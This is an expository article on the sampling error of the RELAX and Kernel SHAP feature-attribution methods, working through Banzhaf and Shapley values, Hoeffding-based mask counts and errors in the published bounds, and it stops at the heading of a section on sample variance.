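# RELAX and Kernel SHAP as randomised estimators: error bounds, sample counts and variance

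## How masking becomes an importance score, and why it is sampled

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output for a single input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, by scoring how much each part of the input influenced that output. Many need no access to the model's internals. They hide some parts of the input, run the model on what remains and compare the outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 published methods that work this way and describes each by how it removes parts, which number it takes from the model, and how it turns those numbers into a score for each part.

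RELAX and Kernel SHAP belong to this family. RELAX (representation learning explainability) explains feature extractors, which are models that turn an image into a vector, called its representation, before any classification. Kernel SHAP works on any model with a numerical output. It approximates the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Both methods choose at random which parts to hide, so two runs on the same image give slightly different scores, neither of them exact.

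Both methods sample masks because evaluating every mask would take too much computation. An input with $d$ parts can be masked in $2^d$ ways, each keeping some parts and hiding the rest. In game theory terms, the visible parts form a coalition, $S$. The value function $v$ assigns a number to each coalition, usually the model's output on the partly hidden input.

Hiding one part at a time takes only d + 1 model runs, one for each part and one for the intact input, and several older methods do this. But if either of two patches is enough for the model to recognise a dog, hiding one of them changes nothing, so both score zero. To catch such cases, a method has to hide parts in combination. Covert and colleagues point out that computing several of these methods exactly, including the Shapley value, then requires all $2^d$ subsets unless one assumes something about the model or the data. For a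 7 × 7 grid of patches, d is 49 and $2^{49}$ is about 563 trillion. At a thousand model runs per second, that would take roughly 18,000 years for one image. In practice, people evaluate a few thousand random masks, each of which keeps some parts and hides the others, and estimate the scores from the results.

### A game with three patches

An example with three patches is small enough to work out by hand. Its value function starts at 0.5, adds 0.24 if the mask keeps all three patches, and adds 0.09 if it keeps patch 3.

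| Visible patches | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

Patch 3 is worth something by itself, and there is a bonus for seeing the whole picture. Patches 1 and 2 are interchangeable.

The mask value $M_i$ is 1 if the mask keeps part $i$ and 0 if it hides it. If a patch's score is the average of $v$ times $M_i$ over the eight equally likely masks, patch 1 gets (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.59 + 0.83) / 8 = 0.3025, patch 2 gets the same, and patch 3 gets 0.325. These are target quantities, the exact values a method would return if it evaluated every possible mask with its proper weight.

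An estimator is a formula that turns N random draws into an approximation of the target. Each draw consists of one random mask and the model run it requires. The obvious estimator is the average over the sampled masks. Suppose four draws produce the coalitions {1, 3}, {2}, {1, 2, 3} and the empty one. The estimates for patches 1, 2 and 3 are then 0.355, 0.3325 and 0.355, which are all too high, and patch 1 ties with patch 3. Four other draws, {1}, {1, 2}, {3} and {2, 3}, give 0.25, 0.2725 and 0.295, which are all too low, and patch 2 looks more important than its twin, patch 1.

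The error of an estimator has two components. Its bias is the gap between its average over many repeated runs and the target. Its variance is the spread of those runs around their own average. For an estimate $\hat\theta$ of a target $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) + \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta]-\theta\big)^2 .$$

Covert and Lee (2021) use this split to compare versions of Kernel SHAP in *Improving KernelSHAP*. The square root of the variance is the standard error. A plain average of N independent draws has no bias, and its standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single draw. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many model runs. Estimators that combine their draws in a more complicated way can be biased at every finite N and still be consistent, meaning they converge on the target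 as N grows.

### Where the masks come from

The mask generator in RELAX is older than RELAX. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, built it to explain image classifiers. RISE multiplies an image by a random mask, records the probability that the classifier gives to some class, and scores each pixel by the average probability over the masks that keep it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X\odot M)\mid M_i=1\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f\big(X\odot M(n)\big)\,M_i(n).$$

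Here $X$ is the image, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $M(n)$ is the mask from draw $n$. A pixel scores high if the classifier's confidence tends to stay high under the masks that keep that pixel.

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons not to make such masks by the simplest method, a coin flip for every pixel. Scattered single-pixel changes can act like an adversarial attack and change the output sharply for no visible reason. A larger space of masks also requires more samples, and a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the number of possible masks has more than 15,000 digits.

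The standard error of an average depends on the spread of the values being averaged, not on the number of possible masks, so the argument about sample size is not quite right. Masking single pixels does weaken the signal, because one pixel among 50,176 barely changes the output. The effect of showing or hiding it is tiny compared with the noise from all the other pixels. Coarse cells help because each one affects the output more.

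RISE therefore makes its masks in three steps:

1. Fill a small grid, 7 × 7 in the published experiments, with ones and zeros, each cell independently taking the value 1 with probability p.
2. Enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation to one cell more than the image needs in each direction. For a 224-pixel image a cell is 32 pixels wide, so the enlarged mask measures 256 × 256.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels each way.

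The finished masks have soft edges and values between 0 and 1, and the random offset shifts the cell borders with each draw. Because interpolation only takes weighted averages of cells, the expected mask value is p at every pixel. Neighbouring pixels share cells, so the resulting map is smooth at roughly the scale of a cell.

With p = 1/2, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose empirically. They report that some maps were still noisy and attribute this to the sampling. Their benchmark results look much steadier. In the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the annotated object, RISE reached 87.33 percent with VGG16 on the photo collection PASCAL VOC, with a standard deviation of 0.49 over three runs. That score is an average over a whole test set, where the noise of individual maps mostly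 cancels, so its stability is weak evidence that any one map would look the same on a second run.

### What RELAX computes

RISE needs a class probability, and a feature extractor has none to offer. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2023), in *RELAX*, replaced it with a comparison. Let $h$ be the representation of the full image and $\bar h$ that of the masked image. Their similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

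$$s = \frac{\langle h,\bar h\rangle}{\|h\|\,\|\bar h\|},$$

which lies between 0 and 1 for extractors whose outputs are never negative. If a mask hides something the representation depends on, $\bar h$ turns away from $h$ and $s$ drops. The importance of part $i$ is

$$R_i=\mathbb{E}[s\,M_i],$$

and the estimator is the plain average $\frac1N\sum_n s(n)M_i(n)$. The masks come from RISE's generator with the same 7 × 7 grid, and Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 of them per image, a number they take from an error bound that contains neither d nor the size of the image. Apart from the switch from probability to similarity, the only change to RISE's formula is that RELAX does not divide by $\mathbb{E}[M_i]$. Since that expectation is p everywhere, leaving it out rescales the map and nothing else.

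The definition of $R_i$ looks like a measure of importance, but most of it is not. Any expectation of a product splits into two terms:

$$R_i=\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[M_i]+\mathrm{Cov}(s,M_i).$$

The product $\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[M_i]$ depends on the average similarity between the masked images and the original and on how much of the image the masks keep. It is the same for every part of the image, so only the covariance separates important parts from unimportant ones.

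In the three-patch game, the average of $v$ over all masks is 0.575, so the constant term is 0.2875. The covariances are 0.015 for patches 1 and 2 and 0.0375 for patch 3. The constant therefore makes up about 95 percent of patch 1's RELAX score. A fourth patch with no effect would also score 0.2875, only slightly less than patch 1.

This makes ratios of RELAX scores meaningless. Patch 3 scores 7 percent higher than patch 1, while its covariance is two and a half times as large. The constant can also change for reasons unrelated to the patches. Cosine similarity equals 1 for the intact image, but the toy game gives only 0.83 for it. Adding 0.17 to the value of every coalition would fix that and raise the RELAX scores to 0.3875, 0.3875 and 0.41, with all three covariances unchanged. Rescaling a colour map to the range of its own values hides the constant, but the constant still contributes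 to the sampling error, because every draw adds a large number to measure a small difference.

For masks that switch each part on or off independently with probability p, the covariance has a plain meaning:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,M_i)=p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid M_i=1]-\mathbb{E}[s\mid M_i=0]\big).$$

The covariance between a part's visibility and the similarity is the average similarity with the part visible minus the average with it hidden, times a constant. With the enlarged masks of RISE and RELAX, an unimportant pixel next to an important one shares cells with it and picks up some of its covariance.

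### Banzhaf and Shapley values

That difference of averages has a name in game theory. The Banzhaf value of part $i$ is its marginal contribution, the amount by which $v$ rises when $i$ joins a coalition, averaged over all coalitions of the other parts with equal weight:

$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of all d parts. With p = 1/2 and independent on-off masks, every coalition has probability $2^{-d}$, and the covariance is $2^{-d}$ times the sum of $(M_i-\tfrac12)\,v$ over all coalitions. Pair each coalition that lacks $i$ with the one that adds $i$ to it. Each pair contributes half a marginal contribution, and the total comes to exactly $\psi_i/4$.

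In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) reach the same sum through linear regression. They code each part as +1/2 when visible and −1/2 when hidden, fit an unweighted linear model to $v$ over all coalitions, and prove that the coefficients are the Banzhaf values. The factor of four arises because a regression slope is a covariance divided by a variance, and the variance of a fair on-off mask is 1/4.

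Covert and colleagues had already noted that RISE is close to the Banzhaf value, except that RISE ignores the coalitions without part $i$. This omission does not change the ranking if the values are exact and the masking keeps each part independently with probability 1/2, because the mean with $i$ visible is then the overall mean, which is the same for all parts, plus half the Banzhaf value.

Kernel SHAP aims at something else. The Shapley value also averages marginal contributions, but over the orders in which the parts could arrive one by one. Grouping the orders by how many parts came before $i$ gives

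$$\phi_i=\frac1d\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\bar\Delta_i(k),$$

where $\bar\Delta_i(k)$ is the plain average of the marginal contributions that $i$ makes to the $\binom{d-1}{k}$ coalitions of $k$ other parts. Every coalition size gets the same total weight, whereas the Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so that middling sizes dominate simply because there are so many of them.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values weight the 0.24 bonus in the three-patch game differently. Patch 1 adds this bonus only when patches 2 and 3 are already present. In a random order, patch 1 comes last one time in three, so its Shapley value is 0.24/3 = 0.08. In a random coalition, the other two patches are both present one time in four, so its Banzhaf value is 0.24/4 = 0.06. Patch 3 gets the same share of the bonus plus its own 0.09, so its Shapley value is 0.17 and its Banzhaf value is 0.15.

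| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX target $R_i$ | 0.3025 | 0.3025 | 0.325 | 0.93 |
| Covariance | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.0375 | 0.0675 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Shapley value | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Only the Shapley values add up to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$, here 0.83 − 0.50 = 0.33. This property, called efficiency, lets one read them as shares of the output. The Banzhaf value lacks efficiency, but like the Shapley value, it gives zero to a part that never changes $v$ and equal scores to interchangeable parts, and its scores for a sum of two games are the sums of its scores for each game.

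RELAX and Kernel SHAP therefore estimate different quantities, and no number of draws will make them agree. How much this matters depends on the model. With three parts, the gap between any two Shapley values always equals the gap between the corresponding Banzhaf values (0.09 between patches 3 and 1 in both rows), so the two rankings coincide. They need not coincide with four or more parts. With four, the gap between the values of two parts, A and B, is a weighted average of how much $v$ changes when A replaces B, taken over which of the other two parts are visible. The Shapley value gives weight 1/3 to the case where neither is visible, 1/3 to the case where both are, and 1/6 to each case with one of them. The Banzhaf value gives each case a weight of 1/4. If A contributes more than B when neither or both of the other parts are visible, but less when only one is, A can rank above B by Shapley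 value and below it by Banzhaf value. The two values can differ more on larger grids. If a bonus requires all 49 cells of a 7 × 7 grid, each cell's Shapley value includes 1/49 of it, while each cell's Banzhaf value includes only $1/2^{48}$ of it, which is negligible.

### The Shapley kernel, and how it applies to a representation

Kernel SHAP gets at the Shapley values through a regression. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, approximate $v(S)$ by an additive model, a constant $\beta_0$ plus a coefficient $\beta_i$ for every visible part, and choose the coefficients that minimise

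$$\sum_{S\subseteq D}\mu(S)\Big(\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} .$$

With the Shapley kernel as the weighting $\mu$, the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The kernel's formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, which gives them infinite weight. The model must therefore fit both exactly, so $\beta_0=v(\varnothing)$ and the other coefficients sum to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$.

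The three-patch game can be used to check this result. With d = 3, each of the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones has weight 1/3. Patches 1 and 2 share a coefficient $a$ by symmetry, so the constraint sets the coefficient of patch 3 to $0.33-2a$. The weighted sum of squared errors is then proportional to $6a^2+(0.24-2a)^2+2(0.24-a)^2$, which is smallest at $a=0.08$, leaving 0.17 for patch 3. These coefficients are the Shapley values, even though the additive model fits poorly. It overshoots every single patch by 0.08 and every pair by 0.16, because no additive model can represent a bonus that appears only when all three patches are present.

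An exact fit would again take all $2^d$ coalitions. Kernel SHAP instead draws coalitions with probability proportional to $\mu$ and fits the regression to that sample, so its estimator is not a simple average. Its coalitions are also quite different in size from RELAX's masks. For $d = 49$, about 11 percent of the draws show the model a single cell and another 11 percent hide a single cell. With $p = 1/2$, RELAX's independent masks keep between 18 and 31 of the 49 cells about 95 percent of the time.

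To run on a feature extractor, Kernel SHAP needs one number per coalition, and a representation is a whole vector whose components have no agreed meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, solve this with a small wrapper. One could compute the importance of part $i$ for each component of the representation separately, weight each result by how active that component is on the original input, and add them up. Shapley values are linear in the value function, so the same total comes from a single run on the scalar function

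$$g_x(\tilde x)=\langle f(x),f(\tilde x)\rangle ,$$

the inner product of the original representation with that of the altered input $\tilde x$. For attribution methods whose scores sum to the output up to a constant, the scores of the wrapped model sum to the squared length of $f(x)$, again up to a constant.

This value function is an inner product, not a cosine. The cosine similarity $s$ can also be used as the value function, and it is the natural choice for a comparison with RELAX. The Shapley values then sum to 1 minus the similarity between the full image and the fully hidden one. However, the value function can no longer be read as a weighted sum over components, because the cosine also divides by the length of the masked representation, which changes from mask to mask.

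### Errors that more draws cannot remove

With enough draws, a consistent estimator gets arbitrarily close to its target. Three choices made before sampling determine whether that target is the right one.

Both methods need something to put in place of a hidden part. RELAX multiplies pixels by zero. If zero stands for black, hiding something already black removes nothing, and the method will treat a black object as less important than it is. Lundberg and Lee start from a more principled idea, the model's expected output given the visible features, and describe two simplifications that make it computable. If the features are independent, one can average the output over values of the hidden features from other inputs. If the model is also linear, one can plug in the average values. Each version defines a different $v$ and so a different set of Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP converges to the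 set for the fill it is given. Some software doesn't let the user choose the fill. Euranova's *relax*, the documentation for RELAX in the MUPPET library, lists settings for the number of masks, the grid size, the keep probability and the random seed, but the fill is always zero.

Filling in also produces images unlike any in the model's training data. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a plain canvas, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a more worrying example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. Researchers call this systematic shift towards one class missingness bias. It is a distortion in $v$ itself, not in the estimator,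 so even an unbiased estimator reproduces it.

Sridhar and colleagues sort earlier remedies into more realistic fills, retraining the model on masked inputs, and changes to its architecture. Their own proposal needs less computation. It applies a linear correction to the model's class outputs, fitted so that the prediction on a masked input matches the one on the clean input. This does not carry over directly to RELAX, which has no class outputs to match.

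Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, called tokens, and can leave out the hidden ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples of masked photographs that these models classify correctly after dropping the hidden tokens, but that the convolutional network ResNet-50 gets wrong. Sridhar and colleagues also used a vision transformer for their tumour classifier, but they filled the hidden patches with zeros. Whatever protection this gives therefore comes from dropping the tokens, not merely from using a vision transformer. Dropping tokens also requires masks that are strictly on or off, whereas RELAX's masks have soft edges.

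Wickstrøm and colleagues, however, conclude that the shift did not affect their explanations. They tried replacing the zeros with random noise that had the mean and spread of the training data, and the pointing-game results stayed within about two percentage points. The test shows only that average results were similar for the two fills. Noise drawn separately for each pixel does not look like a photograph either, so both fills could distort the explanations in similar ways. An average over a thousand images can also hold steady while individual maps change.

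In the RELAX experiments, the effect of mask shape depended on the feature extractor. For a ResNet50 trained with labels, replacing the soft masks with square blocks of size 20 raised the pointing-game score on the COCO photo collection from 72.6 to 79.1 percent. For an extractor trained without labels by the SimCLR method, blocks of size 16 lowered it from 68.7 to 60.8 percent. Standard deviations over three runs were at most one point, so sampling noise does not explain these shifts. The importance that RELAX estimates depends on the distribution of the masks.

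The remaining choice is how to measure similarity. Cosine similarity has no parameters to tune, and many self-supervised models already use it in training. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) adopts it for much the same reasons, and notes that alternatives such as the Gaussian kernel have parameters with no principled way to set them for explanations. But cosine similarity ignores the length of the representation. If hiding a patch halves that length without changing the representation's direction, the cosine stays at 1 and the patch counts as irrelevant, while the inner product used by Crabbé and van der Schaar falls by half.

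Wickstrøm and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance, which does depend on vector length, on 100 images. For the extractor trained with labels, the pointing-game score on COCO dropped from 72.7 to 20.0 percent. They suggest that angles matter more than magnitudes, but the drop may instead come from using a distance in a formula meant for similarities. A distance grows when important parts disappear, so $\mathbb{E}[s\,M_i]$ gives those parts the lowest scores unless one flips the sign of the distance. They do not report whether they flipped it.

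## Error bounds for RELAX and the number of masks they require

Estimating the RELAX score $R_i=\mathbb{E}[s\,M_i]$ from sampled masks introduces an error, and Wickstrøm and colleagues prove a theorem that relates this error to the number of masks. The theorem is correct, but the accuracy they claim requires almost nine times as many masks as the 3,000 they derive from it.

Write $\hat R_i$ for the plain average of $s\,M_i$ over N masks, and suppose that $s$ always lies between 0 and 1. Then for any tolerance t and failure probability δ,

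$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\big(|\hat R_i-R_i|\ge t\big)\le\delta .$$

Halving the error tolerance t quadruples the number of masks N. Cutting the failure probability δ from 1 percent to 0.1 percent increases N by only 43 percent, because N depends only logarithmically on δ. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe the formula as a lower bound on the number of masks required, which is easy to misread, because that many masks are always enough and fewer may also be enough.

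### The proof

The proof rests on McDiarmid's inequality. Take N independent random inputs and a function $f$ of all of them, and suppose that changing input n alone can move $f$ by at most $c_n$. Then

$$P\big(|f-\mathbb{E}[f]|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_n c_n^2}\Big).$$

For RELAX, the inputs are the masks and $f$ is the plain average.

1. The expected value of $f$ is $R_i$, because every term in the average has expectation $\mathbb{E}[s\,M_i]$.
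2. Both $s$ and $M_i$ lie between 0 and 1, so their product does too. Swapping one mask for another changes one term by at most 1 and the average by at most 1/N. Hence $c_n=1/N$.
3. The sum of the N squares is $N\cdot 1/N^2=1/N$, and the right-hand side becomes $2e^{-2Nt^2}$.
4. Requiring $2e^{-2Nt^2}\le\delta$ and solving for N gives the theorem.

When $f$ is a plain sum or average, as here, McDiarmid's inequality reduces to Hoeffding's. The derivation of Hoeffding's inequality shows how the bound depends on the range of the averaged quantity, which matters for the attempt to improve the bound.

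Let $Y$ be any random quantity confined to an interval of width $w$. Its variance is at most $w^2/4$, and a fair coin flip between the two ends of the interval reaches that maximum. From this one can show that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(Y-\mathbb{E}Y)}]\le e^{\lambda^2w^2/8}$ for every λ. For N independent copies these factors multiply, and Markov's inequality gives

$$P\big(\bar Y-\mathbb{E}Y\ge t\big)\le e^{-\lambda Nt+N\lambda^2w^2/8}.$$

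The choice $\lambda=4t/w^2$ makes the right-hand side smallest, at $e^{-2Nt^2/w^2}$. Errors in the other direction obey the same bound, so the total doubles. The general requirement is therefore

$$N\ge w^2\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2},$$

where $w$ is the width of the range of whatever one is averaging. The RELAX theorem is the case $w=1$.

### The claim about 3,000 masks

Wickstrøm and colleagues state that their 3,000 masks ensure an error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. Their own formula gives a different number:

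$$N\ge\frac{\ln 200}{2\times 0.01^2}=\frac{5.2983}{0.0002}\approx 26{,}492 .$$

With 3,000 masks and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed error is $\sqrt{\ln 200/6000}$, or about 0.030. For t = 0.01 and the same number of masks, the theorem's upper bound on the failure probability is $2e^{-0.6}\approx 1.10$, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

The theorem doesn't prove the claim, and a simple case shows that it is false in general. Suppose that the masks keep part $i$ half the time, and that the similarity is almost 1 whenever they do. Then $s\,M_i$ is in effect a coin flip between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error after 3,000 masks is therefore $0.5/\sqrt{3000}\approx 0.0091$, and the error reaches 0.01 in more than a quarter of runs. Reducing that share to 1 percent would take about 16,600 masks, so the theorem's mask count is only 1.6 times what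 is necessary in this worst case.

Most real images are probably much easier than this, and Wickstrøm and colleagues measured errors well below their bound. The 3,000 masks may well have been enough for their experiments, but the guarantee that the paper gives for that number does not hold.

The most likely explanation is a mistake in one digit. For t = 0.03 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 2,944 masks, which rounds to 3,000. The figure of 0.01 for t already appears in Wickstrøm and colleagues' first preprint, from December 2021. They last revised the preprint in February 2022, and the journal version of March 2023 repeats the claim.

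*FreqRISE* (2024), which explains time-series models by masking frequencies, cites the theoretical result that 3,000 masks should give a low error, yet it needed 10,000 to converge on AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits. Fewer masks were enough to find the relevant parts of the signal, but not to sort out the irrelevant ones. Even with 10,000 masks, the RELAX formula guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.016, if the model's output lies between 0 and 1.

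### What the guarantee takes for granted

The theorem requires independent draws, which a random number generator provides if the user chooses N before the run. If the user instead stops when the map looks settled, N depends on the results and the theorem no longer applies. The extractor must also process each masked image separately. Some networks left in training mode normalise each image by the statistics of its batch, so one mask affects another's similarity score.

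The range of $s$ is a more serious problem. Wickstrøm and colleagues keep it between 0 and 1 by assuming that the representations come out of a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. But the journal version also includes tests on vision transformers, which normally end in a normalisation step that leaves both positive and negative entries.

The follow-up method *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) runs RELAX ten times on an image and records how often each pixel counts as important. Its proof still assumes ReLU outputs, but for the vision transformer, the representation is the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image.

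If the vectors have negative entries, their cosine similarity can fall to −1. The product $s\,M_i$ then has a range of width 2, which quadruples N. Masked photographs may never produce a similarity near −1, but the bound must cover that case unless it is shown to be impossible.

The theorem also covers only one pixel, which must be chosen in advance. A full map has 50,176 pixels, so if each pixel's error has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the tolerance, about 502 may do so on average. The pointing game makes this worse because it uses the highest-scoring pixel, which may rank highest partly because its error is large.

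The standard remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. To cover d parts at once, one allows each a failure probability of δ/d, which gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

For all 50,176 pixels and 3,000 masks, t is about 0.052, less than twice the single-pixel figure, because t depends on the number of pixels only through a logarithm. The union bound holds even though the pixels share their masks, but it is looser than necessary when their errors are positively correlated, as those of neighbouring pixels are. If the masks consisted of 49 fixed blocks with hard edges, all pixels in a block would have the same score, and the union bound would need to cover only 49 scores.

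Neither paper gives the figures in the following table. They come from putting δ = 0.01 into Hoeffding's inequality.

| What the guarantee covers | Error with 3,000 masks | Masks for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel, $s$ from 0 to 1 | 0.030 | 26,492 |
| All of 49 fixed blocks, $s$ from 0 to 1 | 0.039 | 45,951 |
| All 50,176 pixels, $s$ from 0 to 1 | 0.052 | 80,609 |
| One pixel, $s$ from −1 to 1 | 0.059 | 105,967 |
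| All 50,176 pixels, $s$ from −1 to 1 | 0.104 | 322,433 |

Whether an error of 0.03 is small depends on how far apart the scores are. In the three-patch game, the targets of patches 3 and 1 differ by 0.0225, so their order is guaranteed if both errors are below half that gap. With this theorem, ensuring this with a total failure probability of 1 percent takes 23,670 draws, while computing the whole game exactly takes eight evaluations.

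### A narrower range for the similarity

Ten runs of RELAX with 3,000 masks each would take 30,000 model evaluations per image, so Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues looked for a way to use fewer evaluations. They observed that similarities close to 0 or 1 hardly ever occur in practice, since a mask removes large parts of the image but never all of it. To measure the range, they masked each of 1,000 PASCAL VOC photographs 1,000 times and ran the masked images through a ResNet18. The similarities ranged from 0.50 to 0.84.

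With $a$ and $b$ for these two limits, their theorem requires

$$N\ge(b-a)\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

This formula differs from Hoeffding's inequality in not squaring the width. On its own, that would only make the formula overestimate the number of masks needed, because a width below 1 is larger than its square (0.34 against 0.1156 here).

The main problem is that $b-a$ is the width of the range of $s$, while RELAX averages $s\,M_i$, which is 0 whenever the mask fully hides part $i$. With the soft masks of RISE, at most four grid cells determine a pixel's mask value, so for p = 1/2 all of them are 0 with probability at least 1/16. The product therefore ranges from 0 to $b$, however high the lowest similarity is. In the proof, $a$ and $b$ are at first limits on the terms of the average, which contain $M_i$, but Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues later insert limits on $s$ alone.

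The mistake is easiest to see when every masked image has a similarity of exactly 0.8. Then $b-a$ is zero, so the formula gives zero as the required number of masks. But the plain average is 0.8 times the fraction of masks that keep part $i$, which varies from run to run. With on-off masks and p = 1/2, a single mask gives an estimate of either 0 or 0.8, while the target is 0.4.

The formula also fails within the measured range. Suppose the mask keeps part $i$ half the time, and the similarity is 0.84 when it does and 0.50 when it doesn't. Every condition of the theorem holds, and $s\,M_i$ is 0 or 0.84 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.42. For t = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 736 masks. The standard error is then $0.42/\sqrt{736}\approx 0.0155$, so the tolerance t is 2.26 standard errors. Under a normal approximation, the error exceeds t with probability of about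 0.024, more than twice δ.

RELAX's measured errors were far below the original bound. Wickstrøm and colleagues attributed this to the bound's use of 0 as the lower limit of the similarity $s$, a value $s$ never reaches. That explanation fails because raising the minimum of $s$ leaves the minimum of $s\,M_i$ at 0. Hoeffding's inequality is loose mainly because it allows for the largest variance that the range permits.

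The mistake does little damage to the number of masks that REPEAT uses. For t = 0.035 and δ = 0.05, Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues report that their theorem requires 1,258 masks, but it requires 512. They may have left out $a$, because multiplying by the maximum $b$ instead of $b-a$ gives about 1,265, or exactly 1,258 if $b$ was 0.8355 before rounding. The valid factor for a product that runs from 0 to $b$ is $b^2$, which is smaller than $b$ here.

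| Factor | Value | Masks for t = 0.035, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original RELAX theorem) | 1 | 1,506 |
| $b-a$ (REPEAT theorem as stated) | 0.34 | 512 |
| Reported in REPEAT | – | 1,258 |
| $b^2$ (Hoeffding, product from 0 to $b$) | 0.7056 | 1,063 |

The reported 1,258 masks are therefore enough, as long as no similarity exceeds 0.84. Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues describe their error bound of 0.035 with probability 0.95 as similar to the error in the earlier work, but that work claims a much tighter bound of 0.01 with probability 0.99. They do not comment on the difference.

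They then relax the tolerance to 0.04, partly because they want the ten maps to differ from one another, and use about 1,000 masks per run. If the similarity is assumed only to lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.082 on the failure probability. If the maximum is 0.84, the bound falls to 0.021. For the class token, whose similarity could in principle be negative, the bound is 0.90, which guarantees very little.

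A tolerance of 0.04 is also large compared with the differences in a real map. Wickstrøm and colleagues show the distribution of RELAX scores for one photograph in REPEAT, and nearly all the scores lie between 0.79 and 0.81. They come from the normalised average, which is about twice the plain one when p = 1/2, so on the theorem's scale they span roughly 0.01. An error of 0.04 that varied independently from pixel to pixel would hide these differences. Their maps still pick out objects, which suggests that the actual errors are much smaller, or that neighbouring and distant pixels share much of the error.

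### Making the narrower range count

The idea behind REPEAT's theorem can be rescued by changing the estimator slightly. Pick a constant $c$ between $a$ and $b$ before drawing any masks, subtract it from every similarity, and add back its known contribution at the end:

$$\tilde R_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(s(n)-c\big)M_i(n)+c\,p .$$

On average, the added term exactly replaces what the subtraction removed, so the target is still $R_i$. But each term of the average now runs from $a-c$ to $b-c$, with 0 somewhere in between. The width is $b-a$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

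$$N\ge(b-a)^2\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For t = 0.035 and δ = 0.05, this is about 174 masks, a third of the number the faulty formula gives. The subtraction needs no extra model runs.

Subtracting $c$ from each score works because the plain average estimates the constant $\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[M_i]$ separately for every part, from however many masks happened to keep that part. Suppose four draws in the three-patch game produce the coalitions {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {3}. Patch 1 is visible in three of the four, so its plain average is (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.59)/4 = 0.3975, which is above the target of 0.3025. With $c=0.5$, the estimate is 0.09/4 + 0.25 = 0.2725, which reduces the error from 0.095 to 0.03.

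With this repair, the original figure of 3,000 masks for RELAX also becomes almost right, though only by coincidence and for an estimator that RELAX did not use. If similarities always lie between 0.50 and 0.84, a range of width 0.34, an error below 0.01 with probability 0.99 takes 3,063 masks.

That assumption looks fairly safe for similar images. If another photograph is drawn at random from the same collection and masked 1,000 times with the same ResNet18, each of the 1,001 photographs is equally likely to contain the lowest similarity, and equally likely to contain the highest. The chance that the new one falls outside the range of the others is therefore at most 2 in 1,001. However, the main experiments in REPEAT use a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and some of the images are satellite pictures or small pictures of clothing, so this bound does not apply to them.

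Even for the ResNet18, 0.84 is not a true maximum. If all 49 cells of the grid are 1, the masked image is identical to the original and the similarity is exactly 1. With p = 1/2 this has probability $2^{-49}$, so a million draws will almost certainly miss it, and it has no noticeable effect on the average. But Hoeffding's inequality requires bounds that hold for every possible mask. A proof could allow for rare exceptions by adding their probability to δ, but it would then need an upper bound on that probability, and the largest value in a sample does not provide one by itself.

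### Using the sample variance instead

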